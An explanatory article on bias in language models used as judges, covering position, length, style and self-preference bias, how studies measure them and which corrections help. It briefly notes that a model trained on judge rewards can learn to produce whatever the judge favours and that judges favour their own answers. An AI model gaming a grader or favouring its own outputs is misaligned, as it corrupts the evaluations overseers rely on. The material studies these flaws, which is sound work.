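# Bias in language models used as evaluators: how it is detected, how it is corrected, and what correction leaves behind

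## How a language model grades another model, and what counts as bias

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes text. Developers and researchers test such models by giving them questions or tasks and grading the answers, and they now often use a second language model to do the grading. The second model is the judge, and the model whose answers it grades is the evaluated model. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and some organisations call the judge an autograder. Someone writes a prompt containing the question, the answer and grading instructions, the judge writes a reply, and a script extracts the verdict from that reply. This procedure does not guarantee that the verdict depends only on how good the answer is. The answer's length, formatting or author can also affect the verdict, and a judge is biased when such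 factors shift its verdicts in a consistent direction.

A script can grade some tasks, for example by comparing a multiple-choice answer with the key or running code against tests. But an essay or a medical explanation has no single right wording, and the older automatic measures for such text mostly count the words it shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe expert graders as the most thorough alternative, but also as expensive, hard to scale and prone to inconsistency. Language models are cheaper judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, put the cost of one evaluation at about $0.001 with a mid-tier model and $0.015 with a stronger one. Model judges are also fast. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, had each of three models judge 2,500 pairs of answers twice on a single workstation, which took between 49 minutes and about two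 hours per model.

In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, suggests using language models to grade test items whose answers no program can verify. It also warns that automating grading can lead evaluators to measure what a machine scores easily instead of what they meant to measure.

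Uses of the judges' verdicts include public leaderboards and safety testing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine evaluations, at least four of which judges help grade. For safety testing, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a tool called Petri, in which one model simulates a scenario and a judge scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. Every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 has gone through Petri, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models sabotage AI research.

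Verdicts also serve as training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that earns high numbers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that judges extend this method to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the judge's quality. The judge can be inexpensive, at about $12 for 50 training steps in one demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026). But a bias does more damage in training than on a leaderboard, where it misplaces a model in the ranking, because the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the judge favours. Gu and colleagues therefore warn that feedback from judges may amplify a bias and pass it on.

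### Three formats for a verdict

Suppose the question is why the Moon has phases.

In the first format, the judge scores a single answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt in which the judge writes out its reasoning and then rates the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. An answer that explains the geometry correctly but rambles might get a 7. The scale can also have only two grades, correct and incorrect, and the prompt can include the right answer. Artificial Analysis uses a judge this way on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, where the judge only decides whether the model's answer matches the answer key.

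In the second format, the judge chooses between two answers. If answer A says that we see varying portions of the Moon's sunlit half and answer B says that the Earth's shadow causes the phases, the judge should return "A". Most set-ups also allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. Many verdicts together give a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, or an Elo rating like those used in chess.

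In the third format the judge checks an answer against a list of criteria, known as a rubric. For the Moon question the list might be: says that the Sun always lights half of the Moon (weight 2); says that the phase depends on where the Moon stands relative to the Earth and the Sun (weight 2); gives the length of the cycle (weight 1). The judge returns true or false for each. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives a common way to turn the verdicts into one number:

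$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $z_k$ is the verdict on it, so the numerator sums the weights of the criteria the answer meets. An answer that meets the first and third criteria gets (2 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. The denominator counts only positive weights because a rubric may also list faults, which carry negative weights and reduce the numerator. Other graders are stricter. For example, Artificial Analysis gives credit on one of its tests only if the answer passes every criterion.

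### Random error and bias

Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a judge may grade the same answer differently on two occasions. If its scores scatter evenly around the deserved one, so that an answer worth 7 gets a 6 one time and an 8 the next, the errors largely cancel when averaged over many answers. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so quadrupling that number halves the error.

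Bias doesn't shrink in this way. If a judge adds half a point to every answer with bullet points, the average over ten thousand such answers is still half a point too high. Researchers have given names to several biases of this sort:

- Position bias is favouring an answer for its place in the prompt, for instance because it comes first.
- Length bias, or verbosity bias, is favouring an answer for its length, usually the longer one.
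- Style bias is favouring an answer for its formatting or tone, such as headings, emojis or cheerfulness.
- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants.
- Family bias is the same tendency towards answers from other models of the judge's own developer or model series.

Self-preference and family bias are harder to establish than other biases, because a judge's own answers may deserve the high marks it gives them. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) argue in *Play Favorites* that distinguishing favouritism from better work requires a score from an independent grader.

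### Counting a judge's errors

The usual check is to compare the judge's verdicts with reference labels, which come from people or an answer key. In this invented example, the judge passes or fails each of 100 answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer (by the reference labels) | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Bad answer (by the reference labels) | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

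Agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the reference give the same verdict, here (63 + 18) / 100, or 81%. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 63 / 70, or 90%. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 18 / 30, or 60%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.90 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.50. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge no better than chance.

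The judge's raw score for this model is 75%, although only 70% of the answers are good. Twelve undeserved passes outnumber seven undeserved fails, and the surplus stays even if pure chance decides which bad answers slip through. With pass/fail verdicts, then, errors that look random one at a time can still add up to a bias in the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the raw score that one should expect, which in the terms used here is

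$$\text{expected raw score} = J \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity})$$

For the table, this gives 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.40 = 0.75. The formula doesn't depend on the number of answers, so grading more of them won't reduce the error. The direction of the error depends on the evaluated model. This judge would give a model with 50% good answers a score of 65%, which is too high, and a model with 90% good answers a score of 85%, which is too low. At a true rate of 80%, the two kinds of error cancel.

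In that example, a real gap of 40 points is measured as 20, which is the real gap multiplied by J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by J for this reason, or by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges identically. Multiplying by J assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. A judge with family bias violates this assumption because it passes more of the bad answers written by models from its own family, and the measured gap can then grow, shrink or change sign.

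Plain agreement is a poor substitute for J when one kind of answer is rare. A judge that passed everything would agree with the reference on 70 of the 100 answers above, but its J would be 0. Collot and colleagues give a less extreme case from a test set of 1,000 items, 8.3% of which were violations that a judge should catch. One judge was right on 90% of the items but caught only 57% of the violations. Another was right on 85% of the items and caught 76% of the violations. The second judge is better by J, at 0.61 against 0.49. Cohen's kappa, another common statistic, subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, and is about 0.53 for the table. Like plain agreement, kappa depends on how common good answers are in the sample.

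All these figures come from samples, so each needs a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would contain the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. For a share $p$ of $n$ answers, the simplest version is $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The raw score of 75% on 100 answers has an interval of about 66.5% to 83.5%. With 10,000 answers, the interval would narrow to between 74.2% and 75.8%, which excludes the true 70%. This kind of interval accounts only for sampling error, so a narrow one around a biased score is arguably worse than none, because it makes the score look more accurate than it is. The judge's error rates are also uncertain. The specificity in the table was estimated from only 30 bad answers, and its interval runs from roughly 42% to 78%.

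### Reference labels and altered copies

Bias is always measured relative to a baseline, either reference labels or the judge's own verdict on a copy of the answer that differs only in something irrelevant to quality. The 2023 MT-Bench study, an early test of judges, helped to establish the second approach. Soumik built pairs in which a fair judge should declare a tie, such as the same content with and without formatting. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version suspected of being favored minus the share in which it picks the other. If a judge picks the formatted version in 25 of 50 pairs, the plain one in 10, and calls the rest ties, its style bias is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3.

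The main advantage of altered copies is that they need no human labels, but the alteration must not change the quality of the answer. Swapping the order of two answers meets this condition. Padding an answer might not, because, as Gu and colleagues point out, a lengthened copy may also differ in fluency or style. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge a sample of the pairs to see whether the formatted version was better. Altered copies also reveal only a judge that changes its verdict when it shouldn't, so a judge that prefers a confident falsehood in either order passes the swap test.

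Reference labels can expose that judge if the people who assigned them are right, but people often disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. Clearer criteria help. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people checked 90 responses for specific violations, and the two people agreed 88.9% of the time. The paper's judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other.

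A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends partly on whom the developer hired to label the answers. Jha compared the labels of crowdworkers and screened experts on 2,885 pairs of answers where each group was unanimous. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of the pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. These were the easy cases, since on the full set of 10,461 pairs the two experts contradicted each other about half the time. All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points. The disagreements between the groups largely cancelled in the totals, and both groups ranked the six models in the same order. However, Jha estimates that with ten models, a change of labellers would change the rank of at least one with a probability of 86%.

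Collecting more labels per item reduces disagreement caused by carelessness, but graders also disagree for other reasons. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate lapses of attention from real differences in how people read the task, and both from the effect of a form that allows only one answer. A grader who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable still has to tick one box, so a majority vote produces a single label for an item with two defensible ones. In their experiment on toxic comments, the judge that looked best by the usual comparison did 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for such items. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, describes a similar case from a Thai bar-exam study, in which three examiners split over the same answer because the grading rules didn't cover the point. Of 26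 model judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's reading and would look accurate against a majority label. None reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible.

Human graders also have biases. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite earlier work that found style bias in people as well as in judges. If the labellers and the judge both favour long answers, comparing them will show little or no length bias, however strong the shared preference is. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human verdicts as the truth and assume that any disagreement among them is absent or already resolved. Calculations of this kind need some such assumption, so "unbiased" can only mean unbiased relative to the people who supplied the labels.

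## Changing the order, length and formatting of answers to expose a judge's bias

The usual test for position bias is to show a judge the same two answers in both orders and count how often its verdict changes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran this test on three judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 questions in their MT-Bench set twice, which gave pairs of similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. When a verdict changed, the judge had usually picked whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 did this on 75% of the pairs.

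The first answer was also labelled "Assistant A", so the judges might have favoured it for its name rather than its position. Zheng and colleagues therefore renamed the assistants. GPT-4's results hardly changed, but much of Claude-v1's apparent position bias turned out to be a preference for the name. After the renaming, it favoured the first answer on only 11.2% of the pairs and the second on 28.7%.

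They suggested two remedies. The more cautious one is to count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. The other, which needs only one judgment per pair, is to randomize the order of the answers and rely on a large number of questions to average out the effect of position.

### Inconsistency and a lean towards one slot

The number of changed verdicts doesn't show whether a judge favours one slot. In this invented example, two judges each compare 100 pairs of answers in both orders. Each pair has one answer from model P and one from model Q.

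| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both orders | 70 | 70 |
| First slot in both orders | 15 | 28 |
| Second slot in both orders | 15 | 2 |

Both judges change their verdict on 30 pairs. Suppose that P and Q each win 35 of the other 70. If P's answer always comes first, Judge X gives P 35 + 15 = 50 wins and Judge Y gives it 35 + 28 = 63. If P's answer always comes second, X still gives it 50, but Y gives it 35 + 2 = 37. Under Judge Y, P wins or loses by 26 points depending only on the order. Averaging the two orders gives P a 50% win rate under both judges. This removes Y's bias toward the first answer from the win rate, but it doesn't show which answer was better in the 30 pairs where the verdict changed.

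Judge X might not be sensitive to order at all, since random error alone could change its verdict on some pairs. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (a different work from Soumik's, despite the title), use three measures to distinguish these cases:

- Repetition stability is how often a judge repeats itself on an identical prompt. For each prompt, they take the share of trials that gave the most common verdict, then average over prompts. Verdicts of A, A and B give 2/3.
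- Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. It is 0.70 for both judges above.
- Preference fairness is the direction of the lean. It runs from −1, if the judge always picks the first slot, to +1, if it always picks the last, and 0 means no lean.

If $f$ pairs lean towards the first slot and $l$ towards the last, the formula for preference fairness starts from

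$$\text{PF}_{\text{raw}} = l \cdot \frac{l}{f+l} - f \cdot \frac{f}{f+l} = l - f$$

and then rescales the result by its largest and smallest possible values. For Judge Y, $l - f$ is 2 − 28 = −26 out of a possible −100, so its preference fairness is −0.26. For Judge X it is 0. A pair also counts as leaning towards the first slot if the judge picks that slot in one order and declares a tie in the other.

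Shi and colleagues applied these measures to 15 judges and about 40 evaluated models on 22 tasks, with more than 150,000 judgments. The capable judges were stable enough on repeated prompts that chance could not explain their position bias. The direction of the bias varied, and the same judge could favour the first answer on one task and the last on another. Prompt length had little effect, but the gap in quality between the two answers had a large effect, and verdicts changed more often when the answers were close. Part of this relation comes from how the gap was measured. Shi and colleagues estimated it from the judges' own win rates and counted every inconsistent pair as a tie, which pulls a win rate towards 50% and makes the gap look smaller.

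High repeatability is sometimes offered as a sign that a judge is sound, but it does not rule out position bias, since a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives two examples among 16 judges. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability score of 0.992, the highest in the study, and a position-bias score of 0.192, among the worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability and 0.125 for position bias.

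### Soumik's trial of nine strategies

Soumik's trial measured several biases in the same judges and tested whether a better prompt or procedure reduces them. It compared nine strategies, including a plain baseline prompt. Two change only the prompt, either to request step-by-step reasoning before the verdict or to have the judge score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5. Two others call the judge more than once, either with the answers in both orders or at several randomness settings with a majority vote. One gives the judge a reference answer, and one uses a panel of judges from different developers. The "combined budget" strategy puts the reasoning and the five scores into a single prompt, runs it in both orders, and records a tie if the two verdicts disagree. The ninth strategy is a more expensive combination.

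Soumik tested five judges on three datasets: 400 comparisons from MT-Bench with human labels; 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing; and 375 pairs made for the study. This last set came from 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. For the style pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once in markdown (a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type) and once as plain prose. Soumik showed each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first answer would not be mistaken for a preference for markdown. For the length pairs, the same model expanded answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts.

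This table gives each judge's bias scores under the plain prompt and its agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench. A positive bias score means the judge favoured markdown or the longer answer.

| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, combined budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
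| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

Under the plain prompt, style bias was the largest bias in four of the five judges, and Llama was the exception by a narrow margin. Two people, Soumik and a volunteer, judged 30 of the style pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. The four judges with the highest style bias chose it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o chose it on 53%. Two people are a small sample, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is far above any plausible estimate of what people prefer. The bias also depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 picked markdown every time on mathematics but showed no net preference on creative writing. Some of the preference in technical answers could be legitimate, since headings and lists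 may help there.

Some judges favored longer answers and others favored shorter ones, so subtracting a fixed penalty for length would make some judges worse. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs out of 50 and may be chance, while Llama's +0.44 is a net difference of 22 pairs.

Soumik added a control for length, because a judge that prefers expanded answers might be rewarding thoroughness, while one that doesn't could be failing to notice it. In 25 further pairs, the shorter answer was a copy of the full one with about 60% of the text cut off. Every judge picked the full answer, which really is better, in 88% to 100% of the pairs. This shows that Claude and GPT-4o recognise a more complete answer even though they don't reward padding. It doesn't rule out a length bias in the other three, since a judge that chose only by length would also pick the full answer every time.

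### Why position bias looked negligible

Soumik tested five judges for position bias by putting the same answer in both slots and allowing a tie. The bias was at most 0.04 in every judge, which Soumik calls negligible, attributing the improvement on earlier studies to better training. But this test is easy to pass. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues' judges always called identical answers a tie, yet they changed many verdicts on similar answers when the order was swapped.

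Soumik's own MT-Bench results also support this. Running the plain prompt with the answers in both orders, and recording a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed, raised the share of ties from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o. Most of the new ties must be pairs on which the order changed the verdict. Soumik calls this position sensitivity and distinguishes it from position bias. Judge X's behavior above is similar, because its errors cancel in the total but its individual verdicts depend on the order.

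Other studies found larger effects. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three smaller judges changed between 25.3% and 76.2% of their verdicts on 1,120 pairs. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, with each summary cut to about a tenth of its article's length. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout.

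The layout also largely determined which slot a judge favoured. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the last slot 3.6 times as often as the first when the article was at the end of the prompt, and the first slot 52 times as often as the last when the article was at the start. A lean measured with one prompt template is therefore weak evidence of how the same judge will lean under another.

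Zarei and colleagues attribute the bias to making the judge choose between summaries so similar that it had little besides position to go on. Disagreement between orders fell by 44% to 65% when they allowed the verdict "equal" and asked the judge to reflect and decide criterion by criterion. Their explanation also accounts for Soumik's low figure, because a judge that can declare a tie between identical answers never has to choose by position.

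### What the best strategies change

The combined budget strategy gave the largest gains on MT-Bench: 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Soumik tested 20 combinations of judge and strategy, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 would look significant by chance. The Holm–Bonferroni correction therefore requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Both gains remained significant after the correction. A 7.3-point gain for Claude from step-by-step reasoning also remained significant in Soumik's regression analysis, but not in a simpler paired test. Two smaller gains, 4.7 points for Flash from the swap and 4.5 for Llama from the combined strategy, were not significant after correction. No strategy detectably improved Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, though 400 comparisons were enough to detect only gains of about 4 to 5 points or more.

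Agreement with people was highest for Flash with the combined strategy, at 71.0% (confidence interval 67% to 76%). Some of Flash's gain may come from using the tie option more often. In 400 comparisons, it gave 17 ties under the plain prompt and 65 under the combined strategy, while the human labels contain 97. More frequent ties can't explain Claude's improvement, since Claude's ties fell from 98 to 50.

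Higher agreement did not mean less bias. Claude's style bias was 0.68 under the plain prompt and 0.73 under the combined strategy, which improved its agreement most. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered Claude's style bias to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, which is still a strong preference for markdown. The combined strategy also moved four of the five judges towards longer answers, with GPT-4o's length bias going from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. If the people who labelled MT-Bench also liked longer answers, a judge could agree with them more by becoming more biased. Soumik found no strategy that reduced length bias in every judge. AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, instead uses regression to remove the estimated effect of length after judging.

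Swapping the order of the answers can also make a judge less accurate. On LLMBar, running the plain prompt in both orders cut GPT-4o's agreement with the answer key from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%. When the two verdicts disagreed, the pair was recorded as a tie. This discarded correct verdicts, and a tie is never correct on LLMBar because one answer is always better. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's score on the same dataset from 74.0% to 87.0%. Soumik recommends such reasoning as the default for an untested judge, and recommends stripping or standardising the formatting before any judge sees the answers.

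The experiments ran between April and June 2025, and the five judges are now well behind the strongest models. Newer judges may do better, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found across four datasets that stronger judges still had some position and length bias, though less than weaker ones.

### Biases beyond position, length and markdown

Soumik chose in advance which biases to measure. *Auditing the Judge*, a preprint from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, instead identifies biases from the judge's verdicts. Its method, HUB-J, collects cases in which people and a judge disagree and searches them for features that the judge seems to favor. It then takes cases in which they agree, rewrites an answer to add one such feature, and counts how often the judge reverses its verdict.

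EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a preprint in which researchers began with 1,830 cases, from five public datasets, where the judge contradicted a unanimous human verdict. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average across judges, and 39.4% for GPT-4o. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. The article's subheading gives 28.6% as the mean for all five features, but the five figures average about 16%. In a separate test, changing the length of an answer reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts. The preprint also proposes a correction that estimates each feature's effect by regression and subtracts it, without retraining the judge. It repaired about 31.8% of the shifts that the researchers attributed to bias, leaving roughly two thirds.

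*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a test set covering twelve biases. Seven concern the surface of an answer, such as its length, a confident tone, flattery of the user or a reference to an authority. Two concern the context, two concern the gender or race suggested by an answer, and one concerns the answer's position. The paper's examples use the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. In the example of authority bias, the wrong answer cites volume 4 of the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy". In the example of bandwagon bias, the prompt claims that 90% of people believe the wrong answer is better.

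JudgeBiasBench separates bias from error by counting only comparisons that the judge got right before the researchers added a misleading feature. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36, for example, has made an arithmetic error but may not be biased. The researchers sampled 500 comparisons for each bias and tested 18 judges, including seven that output only a number. They found marked biases among both these and the other judges, and different judges were vulnerable to different features. Training judges on examples with such features reduced the biases and largely preserved the judges' general ability, but it requires access to the judge's weights, which developers who use another company's judge usually don't have.

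Reversing a rating scale can reveal a bias in how a judge uses the numbers, which none of these comparisons would detect. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. On the normal scale, 5 means excellent and 1 means poor. They swapped these meanings, left the criteria unchanged, and converted each reversed score $s$ back by taking $6 - s$. A judge that follows the descriptions should give an excellent answer a 5 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed scale, which converts to 5. A judge biased toward the number 4 gives a 4 both times, and its second score converts to 2.

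Some of the disagreement between the two versions is random, so Kim and colleagues also ran the normal version a second time. They measured the effect of reversing the scale as the agreement between the two normal runs minus the agreement between a normal and a reversed run. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own normal scores 97.7% of the time and gpt-5.4 86.2%. Their normal and reversed scores agreed on 80.8% and 81.9% of the items, so reversing the scale lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and about 4 for gpt-5.4. Without the second normal run, the two models would have looked almost equally robust.

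Reversing the scale caused more disagreement than repeating the evaluation in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five datasets. In 30 of them, the difference was over 2 points, the margin allowed for noise. On one dataset, reversing the scale also led two of the seven judges to rank a different model first.

Their remedy, like the swap, is to score each answer with the scale running in both directions and average the results. Agreement with human ratings rose in 13 of 14 comparisons, usually slightly, and agreement with the labels of three other datasets rose in 17 of 21. The procedure requires scoring every answer twice, and it can't recover information missing from the judge's scores. If a judge gives every answer a 4 on both scales, every average is 3, because a 4 on the reversed scale converts to a 2.

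### Where the method can mislead

Apart from swapping the order of two answers, most alterations risk changing an answer's quality. Turning prose into a list can drop the links between points, and adding a confident tone can turn a justified "probably" into a false certainty. A judge may therefore be right to react to such a change. Zheng and colleagues left open whether judges favor their own answers, because they could not give one model's answer the style of another without risking a change in its quality.

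A length limit has the same weakness. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons when the models wrote freely, and 57% when each model had to rewrite its summary until it fitted the limit. Length probably explains most of that drop, but a model shortening its summary also chooses which facts to leave out, so the two sets of summaries differ in content too.

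To guard against altered content, Zhou and colleagues have a strong language model compare the answers after the alteration, and they discard the pair if the model's preference has reversed. This filter removes pairs in which the alteration changed which answer is better. It may also remove pairs in which the misleading feature biased the filtering model, and a bias common to many models would show most clearly in those pairs. JudgeBiasBench could therefore understate the biases that judges share.

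A second limit is that altered copies reveal only the biases that someone thought to test. The tests in Soumik's 2025 trial, for example, would not have shown whether the direction of the scale affects a judge. *BiasScope* (2026) uses language models to search automatically for unlisted biases, and it found some in judges of several families and sizes. HUB-J draws its candidate biases from cases where judges disagree with people, which ties them to real verdicts but misses any bias that people and judges share. Neither method can show that the list of biases is complete.

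A judge can also pass these tests by ignoring the answers. If it declared every comparison a tie, it would score zero for position, length and style bias on Soumik's pairs, and only its verdicts on the truncated answers would reveal the problem. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit preserves what the test is meant to measure, and it must change when a small edit alters what the test is meant to measure.

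Chen and colleagues also tried to predict the labels in five public datasets from the surface form of the answers alone. Their predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. The best judge in Soumik's trial matched 71.0% of the labels in its MT-Bench sample. The two figures come from different samples and may treat ties differently, so the gap is only a rough guide, but a judge could evidently agree with people about two-thirds of the time without assessing the content.

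## Testing whether a judge favours its own answers

To test whether a judge favours its own answers, researchers have to work out how many of its votes for those answers are deserved. They can't settle the question by comparing an answer with an altered copy, because they can't change who wrote an answer without changing the answer itself.

Suppose that a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. An impartial judge of two equally good models would pick each about 50 times, so there are 20 extra picks to explain. An answer key then shows that the judge's answer was the better one on 65 questions. Quality accounts for 15 of the 20 extra picks, which leaves 5 unexplained.

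Those 5 points are the difference between two kinds of error, as the full (invented) results show:

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer is better | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| Other answer is better | 18 | 17 | 35 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge was wrong on 31 of 100 questions. It gave itself 18 wins it didn't deserve and missed 13 it did deserve. The 18 undeserved wins could be favouritism, but with this many errors, the judge could also just be bad at the task, whoever wrote the answers.

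### Recognition and familiarity

Two studies that first appeared in 2024 gave different explanations of how a judge could favour its own answers when nobody tells it which ones they are. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposed that the judge recognises its own writing. In its experiments, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two collections. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and was asked in separate prompts which summary was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

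The models also preferred their own summaries, which could be shown without human labels. If GPT-4 prefers its own summary to Llama 2's 70% of the time, a Llama 2 with the same standards would prefer its own 30% of the time. The two rates would then add up to 100%, but for every pair of models they added up to more. The models' standards therefore differ in their own favour, though this test can't show which of them is wrong.

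To test whether self-preference is linked to self-recognition, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a small set of examples. After training on summaries of 500 articles, both models recognised their own work more than 90% of the time. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship.

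A correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, as the paper acknowledges. A further experiment came closer to a causal test by labelling each summary with its author, sometimes falsely. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name. On the other collection, and for Llama 2 on both, the labels made no clear difference. (Anthropic has since tested its own judges with authorship labels.)

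Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added human verdicts, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models. Their measure is how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer, minus how often it agrees when they prefer the other one. In the invented table, this is 52/65 − 17/35, or about 0.31. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they didn't. The difference of 0.520 was the largest among eight judges, three of which undervalued their own answers.

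That figure probably overstates GPT-4's favouritism. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 comparisons, so some of the other 278 votes may be mistakes that a good judge should overrule. A capable judge that wrote neither answer might show a similar gap, but the measure doesn't include such a judge.

Wataoka and colleagues also suggested that judges may favour their own answers because the text is familiar, a simpler explanation than recognition. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the words of a text better. Four of the six judges they examined favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. Since a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, self-preference could be a by-product of this broader preference. The same preference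 might also benefit models trained on the judge's output, which a later section covers. However, the six judges didn't include GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because its perplexity values weren't available.

### Questions with an answer key

Votes on open-ended answers depend partly on taste. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programming tasks checked by tests (MBPP+). Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. To separate deserved from undeserved self-preference, the researchers looked at comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct.

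They calculated two figures, which they call legitimate and harmful self-preference. Legitimate self-preference is the share of a judge's votes for itself that are correct. In the invented table, it is 52/70, or 74%. Harmful self-preference is how often the judge votes for itself when its own answer is wrong and the other is right. In the table, it is 18/35, or 51%.

Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model in the group, scored about 97% on the first measure and 86% on the second on MATH500. Both scores can be high because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose that it has the right answer in 960 of 1,000 such comparisons and votes for itself in 950 of them. In the other 40, where its answer is wrong, it votes for itself 34 times. Then 950 of its 984 votes for itself are correct (97%), although it votes for itself 85% of the time when its answer is wrong.

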